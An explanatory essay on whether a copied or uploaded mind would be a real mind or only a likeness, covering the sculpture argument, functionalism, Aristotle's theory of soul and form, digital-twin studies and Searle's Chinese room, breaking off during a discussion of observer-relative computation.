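# Whether a Copied Mind Would Be a Living Mind or a Sculpture of One

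## What the sculpture argument claims

The sculpture argument is an objection to the idea that engineers could copy a human mind into a machine. Its defenders accept that a replica of a person, meaning anything made to reproduce the person or their brain, might one day be extremely accurate, but they deny that accuracy is enough. They compare a replica in silicon or software to a bronze statue of a runner, which has the runner's shape but does not breathe. On this view, the replica would represent someone's mind without having a mind of its own, and in any case it would not be that person.

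The sculpture argument is usually directed at mind uploading, a hypothetical procedure in which technicians would scan a brain in fine detail, build a model of it and run the model on a computer. The idea appeals most to transhumanists, who hope to use technology to escape the limits of the human body, including death. Many versions of the procedure would destroy the brain during the scan, so whether the person outlives their body depends on whether the upload (the replica made from the scan) is that person or only a likeness.

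### The argument step by step

Comparisons of this kind go back at least to Aristotle's remarks on statues, and modern writers have used photographs, dolls and an animatronic president to make the point. Few of them defend every step below, but the full argument looks roughly like this:

1. A replica of a person in silicon or software reproduces the form of that person's mind (the behaviour, or the pattern of activity in the brain) in a different medium.
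2. To reproduce the form of a thing in a different medium is to represent the thing, not to make another one.
3. So the replica represents a mind without having one. Call this the representation claim.
4. Having a mind takes life, or at least the causal powers of living tissue. Call this the life claim.
5. Silicon and software have neither.
6. So, for this reason too, the replica has no mind.
7. Even a replica that did have a mind would be a second individual, however similar, and not the person copied. Call this the identity claim.
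8. So replication is not a way to survive.

Any one of the three named claims is enough to support the last step, though the life claim also needs step 5. Anyone who hopes to survive by uploading therefore has to refute all three. Someone who only wants to know whether an upload would be conscious, or whether switching it off would wrong anyone, can ignore the identity claim.

Step 2 is false as a general rule. A marble lion is not a lion, but a tune is the same tune on a piano or a flute. The rule holds for things that people classify by what they are made of or how they grew, but not for things classified by their pattern or function. The representation claim therefore depends on which kind of thing a mind is, and a large school of philosophers thinks that minds are the second kind.

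### Functionalism, or what an alarm clock has to do with pain

That school is functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. An alarm clock, for example, is anything that a person can set for an hour and that makes a noise when the hour comes. It can be made with a spring and a brass bell or a quartz crystal and a buzzer, or it can be an app on a phone. Functionalists define pain in the same way, as the state that bodily damage causes and that in turn causes wincing, worry and efforts to make it stop. On this view, neurons are one way among others to fill that role.

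Philosophers call this openness to different materials multiple realizability. Applied to whole minds, it becomes substrate independence, the claim that the same mind could exist in different materials as long as they kept the right organization. Uploading a mind to an ordinary computer requires a stronger claim, computational functionalism, which holds that running the right computation is enough for a mind. Here "mind" mainly means consciousness, or having experience, so that there is something it is like to be the system. *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), a paper by Alexander Lerchner posted by Google DeepMind, rejects computational functionalism, which it describes as the dominant position in current debates about machine consciousness.

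Hauskeller (2012), in *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, retells the best-known objection, from the philosopher Ned Block. If organization is all that counts, then the people of China could together have a mind like yours, provided that each of them followed strict rules for responding to signals from the others. That looks absurd, but Hauskeller, who doubts that uploading would work, does not count it as a refutation, since nobody has tried it. He thinks the question is empirical and that the way to answer it is to produce an accurate emulation of a brain and see what happens. This seems too hopeful. An emulation accurate enough to behave as the original did would report experiences whether or not it had any, so its makers could watch it for years without finding out whether it did.

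Opponents of functionalism often accuse it of confusing simulation with instantiation. Simulating a process means computing how it would unfold, while instantiating it means being such a process. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) makes this accusation with an argument that goes back to the philosopher John Searle. The argument is that nobody should expect a perfect simulation of a mind to become a mind, since nobody expects a perfect simulation of a kidney to filter blood.

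But the fact that something runs on a computer does not show whether it is a simulation or the real thing. If an engineer models a wind-up alarm clock on a computer to find out how its spring will wear, the model only simulates an alarm clock and wakes nobody. The alarm clock app on the engineer's phone is also software, but it is an alarm clock. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) argues along these lines. It grants that a simulation is not automatically an instantiation, and that a device which copies only outward behaviour may lack the inner mechanism that matters for consciousness. The remaining question for any particular system is whether it realizes the causal organization on which consciousness depends, and calling it a simulation does not answer that.

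The answer also depends on how finely the organization has to match. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) arranges theories of consciousness by the level of description each treats as critical. In order, the levels are outward behaviour, computation, the system's intrinsic causal structure, the organism, and the organism in its environment. A replica could match a person perfectly at one level but not at the next.

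### The photograph and the doll

John Wilkins, a philosopher of biology, made a comparison close to the statue in *Why we'll never be downloaded* (2009), a post on his blog Evolving Thoughts. He wrote that a simulation of him would be "no more “me” than a photograph that survives my death". One of his reasons is that a program is about something only because people set it up that way. A program written to simulate the solar system is about the solar system, but one with exactly the same structure that an automatic process produced by accident is not. In the same way, a program is about Wilkins because its makers mean it to be. He also objects that the program could run on a computer built of Lego, and he would be very unhappy to call that himself.

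This proves less than Wilkins wants, because observers may decide what a program is about without deciding whether the machine that runs it has experiences. A functionalist can agree that the label "Wilkins" comes from outside but deny that the causal organization does. Lerchner replies that the computation comes from outside too, because physical activity in a chip is continuous and amounts to symbols only once some experiencing agent has divided it into a finite set of meaningful states. By contrast, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* ties consciousness to organization that belongs to the system itself, which would need no observer to interpret it and which shows up when one part is changed and others respond. Much of the dispute over the representation claim is about whether a computer has such organization and whether it is the kind that matters for consciousness.

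Wilkins also argues that physical differences always bring causal differences. He recalls an experiment in which engineers let a selection procedure "evolve" a circuit on reprogrammable hardware. The result beat anything designed by hand for the task. It included four small circuits that weren't connected to the main one, but removing them made the whole perform worse because they had been affecting the main circuit by electrical induction. A copy of only the logical wiring would have lost this effect. Wilkins expects brains to be like this, down to the molecules, and asks that any new home for his mind have "all the physical properties I do". In the discussion under the post, he recommends building an actual copy, with no computer involved. His objection is therefore to coarse copies, and a fine enough physical copy might avoid it.

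In the published versions of the argument, the closest comparison to a sculpture is the animatronic Abraham Lincoln at Disney World. Wesley J. Smith of the Discovery Institute uses it in *Your Mind Uploaded in a Computer Would Not Be You*, an essay for the magazine First Things. He writes that uploads would be "very sophisticated memorials", and no more the dead person than the robot is the real Lincoln. Smith endorses all three claims without separating them. His sentence "Real life requires a living body" is the life claim in its simplest form, and he supports it mainly by pointing out how closely emotions and bodies affect each other. Egginton (2025) is more careful in *Digital immortality is a metaphysical mirage*. He allows that uploaded memories would amount to immortality if the experience of being the person who had them transferred too. Without that experience, they would be a better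 photo album or memoir. He then argues that what unifies one person's experience cannot move to another body.

The physicist Mark Gubrud compares uploading to voodoo in a guest post for Futurisms, a blog of the magazine The New Atlantis, published on the eve of a transhumanist conference at Harvard. "A voodoo priest can capture a soul and imprison it in a doll", he writes, and proponents of uploading hope to do more or less the same with technology. His objection is that there is no soul to put in the doll, not that dolls are lifeless. Transhumanists say they do not believe in souls, yet they talk of a mind that leaves the brain and arrives in a machine. The roboticist Hans Moravec located a person's essence in the "pattern" and "process" going on in head and body, and called the rest "mere jelly". Gubrud thinks this pattern is the soul under a technical name. Without a soul to transfer,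 uploading would only make a copy of someone and, in any realistic version, kill the original.

Judging this requires distinguishing two senses of "the same". Two prints of one photograph are qualitatively identical, meaning exactly alike, but not numerically identical, because there are two of them. Hauskeller points out that an upload must be numerically identical to you to be you, so being exactly like you is not enough.

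Believers in uploading can reply without appealing to a soul. Two copies of *Ulysses* are two objects but one novel, and the novel survives when one copy burns. Perhaps a person is like the novel. If so, nothing has to travel from brain to machine, and Gubrud's charge of secret dualism is mistaken. Hauskeller takes this reply seriously but asks who is reading the novel. Two people absorbed in the same page of the same book, at the same pace, might for a while have exactly the same thoughts, yet they would still be two people. He concludes that a self is whoever has the content of a mind, not the content itself. He admits that he has shown only that this is conceivable. Still, it puts the burden of proof on those who think that the pattern alone makes the person.

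### How the claims come apart

Each of the three claims can be true while the other two are false, although writers like Smith assert them together.

Lerchner's position allows someone to hold the representation claim alone. He denies that a program could ever have experiences by virtue of being that program, but he says that his argument "does not rely on biological exclusivity". If an artificial system were conscious, it would be because of its physical makeup, and the system would not have to be alive. A person could accept this and also believe that survival consists in psychological continuity, the overlapping chain of memories, intentions and character that links someone at one time to someone at another. They would regard a program as a likeness, but they would accept that a lifeless machine with the right physical makeup could have a mind. If that machine continued someone's chain,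 they would say it was that person.

The life claim could be true on its own. Suppose that minds require life, and that engineers build a silicon organism that draws in energy, repairs its parts, keeps itself going and contains a replica of somebody's brain. If the organism is alive, the replica can have a mind in a new medium, and the representation claim and step 5 would both be wrong. If psychological continuity is the test of personal identity, the organism would also be the person whose brain was copied.

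According to Mind Matters (2025), Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who has done most to popularize uploading, concedes something close to the identity claim in a thought experiment called "You and You₂", which suggests that a copy probably is not really you. A convinced functionalist can agree without giving up functionalism, by holding that the upload thinks and feels but is a different person.

### Four kinds of replica

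People who argue about "a copy" of a person often mean different things by it, and the three claims apply to some kinds of copy more than others.

| Replica | What it reproduces | Representation claim | Life claim | Identity claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model built from a person's records | Answers and manner | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Digital emulation of the brain | The brain's working parts and their interactions, in software | Applies, unless computational functionalism is true | Applies | Applies |
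| Brain of artificial neurons | The same parts and interactions, in physical devices | Doubtful | Applies, unless the devices share the causal powers of tissue | Applies |
| Atom-for-atom biological duplicate | Everything | Does not apply | Does not apply | Applies |

Researchers already build replicas of people from records and call them digital twins. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) defines a twin as a replica built from one individual's real responses to answer new questions as that person would. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 Americans and had an AI interview each of them for two hours about their lives and opinions. They made an agent for each participant by giving the full transcript to a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it) and instructing it to imitate that person.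 On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard American opinion survey, the agents chose the participant's own answer 68.85% of the time. Participants who were asked again two weeks later repeated their own answers only 81.25% of the time, so Park and colleagues gave the agents a normalized score of 0.85. Agents given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71.

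Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got a much less favorable result in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then asked the humans and their twins the same questions in 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, many of them on new material. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748. Versions built from demographic facts alone scored 0.746, the language model with no personal information scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged about 0.20. The twins' answers were closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of their own humans. Other language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not beat the best setting of GPT-4.1, the team's original model.

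The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they used different data and measures. Peng and colleagues worked from questionnaires, and Park and colleagues had found that agents built from interviews do better than agents built from survey answers. Park and colleagues also computed their correlations across questions for each person, whereas Peng and colleagues computed theirs across people for each question, which is a harder test of whether a twin captures anything individual. A twin can be close on average just by giving the answers most people give. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports the same problem with personality questionnaires, where low average error often meant only that a model had stayed near the population's typical scores. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that Park and colleagues compared recorded answers, without asking participants'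 friends or family to tell the agent from the person.

The sculpture argument would still apply to a digital twin with better scores, because the scores measure outward likeness, which a good sculptor also achieves. Functionalism does little to rebut the argument, since a functionalist looks for the causal roles inside a person's head, and a transcript in a prompt only records what those roles once produced. Whether the underlying language model has any experience of its own is a separate question. In illustrative assessments of current models, Chandaria and colleagues arrive at credences from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on their assumptions, and they warn against reading that spread as a measured range.

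Unlike a digital twin, an emulation reproduces the working parts of a particular brain and how they affect one another. If computational functionalism is true, that may be enough to produce a living mind, and the comparison with a statue would fail on its main point. If it is false, an emulation is still only a likeness, though a far more detailed one than a digital twin. All three claims are at issue here, and most of the literature on uploading is about emulation.

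The word "representation" seems wrong for a brain of artificial neurons. Each device would take a neuron's place and receive and send real signals, much as an artificial heart pumps blood rather than representing a heart. Even *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, which argues against conscious machines, distinguishes a physical replica from a computational simulation in making its case. The objection then has to rest on the claim about life, perhaps with support from Wilkins's circuit, which suggests that devices with the right connections may still leave out something that neurons do.

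The biological duplicate has the same atoms in the same arrangement as the original. It breathes, digests and bleeds, so the life claim doesn't count against it, and it is made of flesh, so it isn't a likeness of a mind in a foreign medium. Yet if the original still exists, there are two people, and a pin stuck in one hurts only that one. Gubrud explicitly extends his objection to copies that match a person at the molecular level. When a reader asked him why people do not lose their identity as their proteins are replaced, he answered that each of us is a single body, continuous from birth to death, and that no deeper fact makes us the same over time. A duplicate in flesh lacks that continuity just as a program does, so if he is right, silicon is not what prevents a person from surviving as an upload. But if the duplicate would be the original person, as anyone willing to step into a teletransporter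 has to believe, then opponents of uploading need a stronger objection than that an upload is a copy.

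## Aristotle on statues and living bodies

In about 350 BC, Aristotle used the comparison between a copy and a sculpture in *On the Parts of Animals* to argue against Democritus, an earlier philosopher. Democritus thought that shape and colour make a man what he is, since everybody recognizes a man by them. Aristotle replied that a corpse has exactly the same shape as a living body but is not a man. He added that a bronze or wooden hand is not a hand "in more than name", because it cannot do what hands do, just as a physician in a painting cannot treat anyone. He compared people who defined animals by their shape to a woodcarver who insists that the hand he has just cut is really a hand.

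Aristotle says in *De Anima (On the soul)* that an eye that has lost its sight is an eye in name only, no more real than the eye of a statue. Scholars call this the homonymy principle. It holds that a thing that cannot perform the function that defines a kind does not belong to that kind, whatever it looks like. Homonyms share a name but not a definition, like the bank of a river and the bank that lends money. Domaradzki (2018) points out in *Primary Substances and Their Homonyms in Aristotle's Teleology* that Aristotle applies the principle to tools as well as body parts, so an axe that had lost the power to chop would also be an axe in name only.

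### The soul as the form of a living body

According to Aristotle, a corpse lacks a soul. By soul (*psuchê*) he means whatever makes a living body alive, not a ghost, so plants have souls too. He explains the soul with a theory he applies to nearly everything, that things are compounds of matter and form. The theory is now called hylomorphism, from the Greek words for matter and form. In a bronze statue of Hermes, the matter is bronze and the form is the shape of Hermes. In more complicated things, the form is a power. Wood and iron, for example, make up an axe when they have the power to chop.

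Aristotle defines the soul as the form of a natural body that potentially has life. "Life" here means feeding oneself, growing and decaying. A "natural" body of the relevant kind can start and stop its own movements, which an axe cannot, so an axe's power to chop is not a soul. A body "potentially" has life only while it has its soul, and Aristotle explicitly excludes a body that has lost it. He also calls the soul a "first" actuality, comparable to knowledge that a person has but is not using, so a man still has a soul while asleep, just as a sleeping geometer still knows geometry.

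On this view, a soul cannot ordinarily leave one body and enter another, just as the shape of Hermes cannot remain after somebody melts the statue. Aristotle therefore did not believe in the kind of soul that Gubrud accuses transhumanists of tacitly assuming.

### Is a prosthetic hand a hand?

The homonymy principle suggests testing whether something is a real hand by checking whether it can do a hand's work. A bronze hand fails this test because it can't grip or feel anything.

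A severed hand also seems to be a hand in name only, but this is harder to say when surgeons can sometimes sew one back on and restore its grip. Ackrill (1973), in *Aristotle's Definitions of Psuche*, saw this difficulty and asked what counts as losing a power. A blunt axe can't chop until someone sharpens it, and a faultless carburettor on a workbench can't inject fuel until someone puts it back in the car, yet most people would still call them an axe and a carburettor. Aristotle does not discuss such cases, and Ackrill suggests on his behalf that only a permanent loss should matter. A severed hand would then remain a hand as long as a surgeon could still restore its grip.

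Suppose a motorized prosthetic hand can hold a cup, turn a key and send pressure signals to the nerves in its wearer's arm. It does the work of a hand but is made of the wrong material. If doing the work is enough, it is a hand, though an artificial one. Aristotle says that nothing without the function is a hand, which leaves open whether everything with the function is one. He also says that a hand "constituted in any but the appropriate way" is not really a hand.

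However, he cares about material for the sake of function. He explains that an axe has to be hard to split wood, so it has to be made of bronze or iron, either of which is hard enough. By the same reasoning, any material that can do everything a hand does is appropriate for a hand. Real prostheses do only some of what a hand does, and they don't heal or grow. Whether their inability to heal disqualifies them depends on whether healing is part of a hand's function or only maintenance that flesh needs to keep working.

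A replica of a physician that took histories, made correct diagnoses and prescribed the right drugs would be doing a physician's job, which a painted physician cannot do. But having a mind may take more than doing a job. We can check whether a hand grips by watching it. The work of an eye is to see, and a camera that correctly reports the colour of a tomato may not see the tomato. If the work of a mind includes having experiences, good conversation does not prove that a replica is doing that work. Aristotle's test supports only the conclusion that a replica is not a statue of a mind if it does the work of one.

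A replica that passed the test would still not be the person who was copied. Aristotle says that no mortal creature can last forever as the same individual, so it reproduces and continues in something like itself, "not numerically but specifically one". A replica with a mind might similarly be another member of its original's kind.

### What thinking has to do with eating

Defenders of the sculpture argument therefore need a further premise, that the work of a mind includes, or at least depends on, feeding and maintaining a body.

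Aristotle seems to support this view. He observes that plants feed themselves without perceiving or thinking, but that no mortal creature perceives or thinks without feeding itself. He compares these powers to a series of geometrical figures, each of which potentially contains the one before, as a square contains a triangle.

Aristotle's evidence does not fully support the comparison. A square must contain triangles because a diagonal always divides it into two, but his claim that every perceiver feeds itself rests on observation of the plants and animals he knew. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Psychology* (2000), his reason for the ordering is that every living creature grows, matures and declines, which it could not do without taking in food. An engineer could answer that a machine is built at full size and so does not need food to grow.

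Two other passages in *De Anima* make the premise harder to defend. In one, Aristotle says that "living" has several senses, among them thinking, perceiving, moving and feeding, and that a thing is alive if it has any one of these powers. By that rule, a replica that really thought would be alive. Critics could not then argue that it has no thoughts because it is not alive, since they would first have to show that it has no thoughts. In the other passage, he says that the power to think seems to be "a widely different kind of soul", which alone can exist apart from the soul's other powers. He admits that he has no evidence about it yet, and he was not thinking of machines. Still, engineers seem most likely to reproduce reasoning, the power that Aristotle is least sure needs a body.

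Aristotle argues that every animal has at least the sense of touch, which it uses to detect food. A creature with touch can feel pleasure and pain, so it also has desires, including hunger and thirst. A replica that never needed to eat might reason well about food without ever feeling hungry. Deng (2026) points out in *Aristotle's Fourfold Progression to Define the Soul* that sight and thought can be idle during sleep, but nutrition must continue from birth to death because a creature dies if it stops. A program, by contrast, can stop for a year and then resume from the same point.

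These are real differences between animals and programs, but they don't show that a mind depends on metabolism. A post on OUPblog describes the view, held by some modern followers of Aristotle, that a single bodily structure gives people both their metabolic and their cognitive capacities. Even if that is true, part of the structure might be enough for thinking. Modern arguments that minds need life are meant to rule this out.

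The word "natural" in Aristotle's definition may be a separate obstacle to calling a replica alive. Domaradzki concludes that hylomorphism rules out equating artefacts with living organisms, which would count against any engineered replica, however well it works. But the definition concerns what a body can do by itself, not how it began. Aristotle accepted that some living things arise spontaneously, so he can't have thought that every living thing must have living parents.

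### Was Aristotle a functionalist?

Scholars have argued since the 1970s, when functionalism was gaining ground, about whether Aristotle would have accepted that a mind could exist in a different material. Hilary Putnam, a leading functionalist, claimed Aristotle as a predecessor, remarking in 1973 that what really interests functionalists, "as Aristotle saw, is form and not matter". Martha Nussbaum developed the remark into a full interpretation in 1978.

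Cohen's *Hylomorphism and Functionalism* (1992) sets out the evidence that makes this reading attractive. Aristotle says that humans feel with their flesh but that some other animals feel with a part "analogous to flesh", so the same sense can exist in different materials. He has the philosopher define anger as a desire for retaliation, and treats the boiling of blood around the heart as only its matter. In the *Metaphysics*, he imagines that every circle anyone has ever seen was bronze. Bronze would still be no part of what a circle is, although people would find it hard to think of a circle without bronze. He then asks whether flesh and bones are part of the form of man, since nobody has ever seen a man without them, and seems to answer no.

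This is as close as Aristotle comes to substrate independence. Cohen admits that the text is hard to interpret and that Aristotle surely did not expect to find the human form in anything but flesh and bones. In a postscript to *The thoroughly modern Aristotle* (1998), Green adds that Aristotle is ambivalent in the rest of the passage.

Myles Burnyeat, a historian of ancient philosophy, rejected the functionalist reading. Functionalists begin with matter that has nothing mental about it and ask how it must be organized to produce a mind. Burnyeat argued that Aristotle had no such conception of matter. Some interpreters take Aristotle to mean that when a person sees a tomato, the jelly in the eye literally turns red, and that this is the physical side of seeing. According to Burnyeat, Aristotle meant only that the eye becomes aware of red, with no underlying physical process to explain the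 awareness. The matter of an animal's body would then be capable of awareness from the start, and nobody could separate the organization from that matter and put it into silicon. Burnyeat did not recommend this theory. He thought modern people can't believe it because they have inherited Descartes's quite different idea of matter.

Cohen replies that even if perceiving is simply becoming aware, Burnyeat has given no argument that it could happen without any change in the body. Green makes a similar objection, but with weaker evidence. He quotes a line where Aristotle asks whether smelling is "also" awareness. The "also" suggests that smelling is a bodily effect as well, but according to Cohen, the Greek word for it appears there in only one manuscript, probably because a scribe misread an earlier copyist's slip.

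Green nonetheless sides with those who deny that Aristotle was a functionalist in the modern sense. He mainly argues against what he calls the transportability thesis, that a mind could in principle move into any body with the right organization. Christopher Shields, who called Aristotle "the first functionalist", had cited Aristotle's remark that an old man with a young man's eye would see as the young man does. Green objects that the remark is about an ordinary living eye and that Aristotle never mentions a prosthetic one. He also quotes Aristotle's complaint about the Pythagoreans, who told stories in which any soul could enter any body. Green thinks Aristotle might have allowed only one exception, a duplicate identical down to the molecules. By 1992 Putnam had abandoned computational functionalism, and he and Nussbaum were defending the weaker claim that a thing's organization is the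 key to its nature.

Green is probably right about the history, but it supports the sculpture argument less than it seems to. Aristotle never mentions prosthetic eyes, which shows that he did not consider them, but not that he would have rejected them. He objects to the Pythagoreans that a soul needs a suitable body. Functionalists agree, since they don't think a mind could run on a brick. They disagree with their opponents about how wide the range of suitable materials is. Aristotle's examples (bronze or iron for an axe, flesh or something like it for touch) show that he allowed some variety, but they don't show how much.

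### Ackrill's problem

The statue comparison also creates a problem within Aristotle's own theory. Bronze exists before the sculptor starts work and after someone melts the statue down, so it can be distinguished from the statue's shape. For the comparison to work, an animal must also have matter that could exist without its form, and Aristotle says this matter is the body. By the homonymy principle, however, a body without a soul is a body in name only, and so are its eyes and hands. A living body therefore could not have been that body without being alive. Ackrill concludes that Aristotle's definition of the soul relies on a contrast that his account of the body rules out.

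Ackrill considers several solutions. Aristotle could relax the homonymy principle, so that a dead body which doctors might revive still counts as a body, but Ackrill is sure that this does not solve the underlying problem. Aristotle could say that the matter is flesh and bone, not whole organs, but he also holds that dead flesh is flesh in name only. Or he could say that the matter is the four elements of ancient physics, earth, air, fire and water. These exist without life, but Aristotle thinks they are too remote from a living body, since earth is not yet potentially a man.

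Ackrill traces the difficulty partly to how living tissue is made. Aristotle thought that flesh came about by processes like cooking, so it has no unchanged ingredients inside it, ready for a form. They disappear like the eggs and sugar in a cake, whereas the timber and screws are still there in a finished cupboard. Ackrill also traces the difficulty to Aristotle's use of "form" for both a thing's structure and what the thing can do. A heap of iron and wood can lack the structure of an axe, but once it has that structure and is hard and sharp enough, it can chop without anything further being added.

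On both Cohen's and Deng's accounts, a statue is a poor guide to what a living body is. Cohen thinks the fault lies with the statue as a model, not with the theory of matter and form. He says that, except in the simplest cases, matter already has a good deal of form in it, and a form limits what its matter can be. Deng concludes that the theory suits artefacts but misses what is special about living things.

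If the form of a living person is a set of powers, nobody can copy it by recording a shape. Copying it would require building something whose materials and structure gave it the same powers. This is awkward for people who hope to upload themselves, because they often imagine a mind as something like the shape of Hermes, which a sculptor can copy from marble into bronze.

But the sculpture argument has the same weakness. Its first premise is that a replica reproduces the form of a person's mind, and the objection is that the medium is different. Aristotle would say that a bronze hand has the shape of a hand but lacks its form, because the form is the power to do a hand's work. He criticized Democritus for confusing shape with form. To deny that a replica has a mind, a critic who follows Aristotle therefore has to name a power that the replica lacks, because anything with the complete form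 of a mind would have a mind.

Ackrill also points out that if one thing has a power and another lacks it, their ingredients or structure must differ in a way that explains this. An atom-for-atom duplicate of a person has the same ingredients and structure as the person, so it should have all the same powers. A computer running an emulation differs from a brain in almost every physical respect, but the critic still has to show that one of these differences matters to thinking or feeling in the way that hardness matters to chopping.

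## Whether a simulated mind is like a simulated storm

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued that brains have intentionality and programs lack it. Intentionality is the philosophers' word for the way mental states are about things, as the belief that it is raining is about the weather. He argued that a computer could run any program, even a model of every synapse in somebody's brain, without understanding anything. His argument concerns understanding, not experience, but later critics of machine consciousness have built on it and often repeat his comparison between a simulated mind and a simulated storm.

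Searle argued against strong AI, which he defined as the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things, and that its program explains how people understand them. He had no objection to weak AI, which treats computers only as tools for studying the mind.

### The Chinese room

Searle took as his example a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The program can tell a questioner that the man did not eat the hamburger, although the story never mentions this, because its programmers have supplied it with general information about restaurants. Searle then imagined doing the program's work by hand:

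1. He is alone in a locked room. He reads English but knows no Chinese, and Chinese characters look to him like meaningless squiggles.
2. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its characters to those in the first. The rules identify characters only by their shapes.
3. They give him a third batch, with more rules that tell him which characters to send back.
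4. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the rules a program and the characters he sends back answers.
5. With practice he becomes so good at following the rules that nobody outside can tell his answers from those of a native speaker.
6. He also answers questions about stories in English, and readers outside find these answers equally good.

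He understands the English stories but not a word of the Chinese ones. Yet he has everything the program could give a computer, so running the program cannot be enough for understanding. Searle later simplified the story. In a 1999 version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the batches of writing are boxes of symbols and the rules are a book.

The Chinese room argument differs from the comparison with a statue, where the objection is that bronze is the wrong material. The man in the room has a working human brain, so the material is right, but he still gains no understanding from running the program.

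### The systems reply and the robot reply

Defenders of strong AI often answer that the man is only one part of a larger system, which also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols. They argue that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man does not, in the same way that a Chinese speaker understands the language although no single neuron in the speaker's head does.

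Searle replied that the man could memorize the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some opponents said the man would then contain two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle answered that the English subsystem knows the stories are about restaurants and hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He added that if the right input, output and program were enough for understanding, his stomach might understand things too, since people can describe digestion as information processing.

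In his reply about memorizing, Searle assumes that nothing inside a person can understand what the person does not, which isn't obvious. The man can correctly answer a question in Chinese about whether the customer ate the hamburger, yet he can't say in English what the story was about. So something in him uses information that he can't access. Searle is right that his opponents have given no independent reason to call this understanding. But his only evidence against it is the man's report that he understands nothing, and the man would report the same thing if there were a second mind in his head.

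According to the robot reply, the program lacks understanding because it has no contact with the world, and its symbols would mean something if engineers put the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that the symbol for a hamburger had some causal connection to hamburgers. Searle pointed out that anyone who makes this reply concedes that shuffling symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese characters that reach him now come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this. He still matches shapes to shapes and understands no more than before. His argument depends on the same assumption as his answer to the systems reply, that if the man inside doesn't understand, nothing does.

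Another reply matters more for uploading because it imagines something close to an emulation, a program that simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a native Chinese speaker as she reads the story and answers the questions. Searle responded by imagining a man who carries out the simulation with water pipes, with each connection standing for a synapse. The man looks up which valves to open and close, and after the right sequence a Chinese answer comes out. Searle thought it absurd that the man and the pipes together might understand Chinese. In his view, the pipes reproduce the formal pattern of the firings but lack the causal powers that let a brain produce mental states.

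He did not say what those powers are, and he denied that only brains could have them. He thought that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours would think, and that Martians with a quite different chemistry might too. Only investigation could settle this, he argued, just as with whether photosynthesis could work with something other than chlorophyll. His position therefore counts against an emulation on a computer but not against every replica, and it leaves open whether the brain of artificial neurons would think.

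### Storms, fires and pocket calculators

Near the end of the paper, Searle asks why anyone ever thought that a simulation of understanding would understand. Nobody expects a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood, a simulated rainstorm to "leave us all drenched", or a simulation of lactation to produce milk. He suspects that people make an exception for the mind because they are still dualists, who think of the mind as separate from the body's chemistry. Gubrud accuses believers in uploading of much the same thing.

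Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett, two of Searle's best-known critics, replied that simulating some things, but not others, produces the real thing. If a computer simulates a pocket calculator down to its circuits, and somebody presses the simulated keys for 17 times 24, the simulated display shows 408. The computer has done the multiplication, because anyone who needed the answer now has it. Likewise, a simulated chess player that finds a checkmate in three moves has really found one. A simulated storm is not a real storm, because a storm has to contain water and moving air. The storm comparison therefore helps Searle only if minds are more like storms than like calculations, which is what he was supposed to prove.

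Searle can answer that even a calculator doesn't do what a person doing arithmetic does. He grants that his adding machine can calculate, but says that a computer that prints 4 in answer to 2 plus 2 has no idea that the symbol means four. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes an even stricter view, that computers do only "as-if calculation". But if we need to know whether a machine means anything by its symbols before we can say whether it really calculates, the comparison with a simulated storm doesn't help us decide.

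*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* adds that simulated water can do some of what water does, though only inside the simulation, where it can float a simulated boat and dissolve simulated salt. We call the simulated storm a failure because its rain doesn't reach us, but a headache only has to reach the person who has it. So if the people around a simulated mind feel nothing, that isn't evidence for or against the mind feeling something. If pain consists partly in a certain chemistry, as lactation does, a simulated mind would not feel pain, just as simulated lactation produces no milk.

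### One gate, two computations

Searle had argued that programs have syntax (rules for handling symbols) but no semantics (meaning). In the early 1990s he decided that this conceded too much, because physical objects do not have syntax by themselves either. Nothing in a chip is a 0 or a 1 until somebody treats it as one, so whether an object is computing, and what, depends on an observer. On a loose enough definition of computation, he said, the wall behind him was running a word processor, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matched the program's steps. He accepted that a stricter definition might exclude the wall, but he thought that computation would still depend on the observer. If he is right, consciousness cannot consist in computation, because a person can be in pain without anyone else interpreting them that way.

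Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, illustrate the point with an example they credit to a 2013 paper by Spencer and colleagues. A logic gate is a small circuit whose output depends on its inputs, and digital computers contain enormous numbers of them. The example gate has two inputs and outputs 5 volts only when both are at 5 volts. The first three columns of the table give the voltages, and the last two give what an observer would record under each way of reading them.

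| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If 5 volts means 1 | If 5 volts means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | 0 and 0 give 0 | 1 and 1 give 1 |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | 0 and 1 give 0 | 1 and 0 give 1 |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | 1 and 0 give 0 | 0 and 1 give 1 |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | 1 and 1 give 1 | 0 and 0 give 0 |

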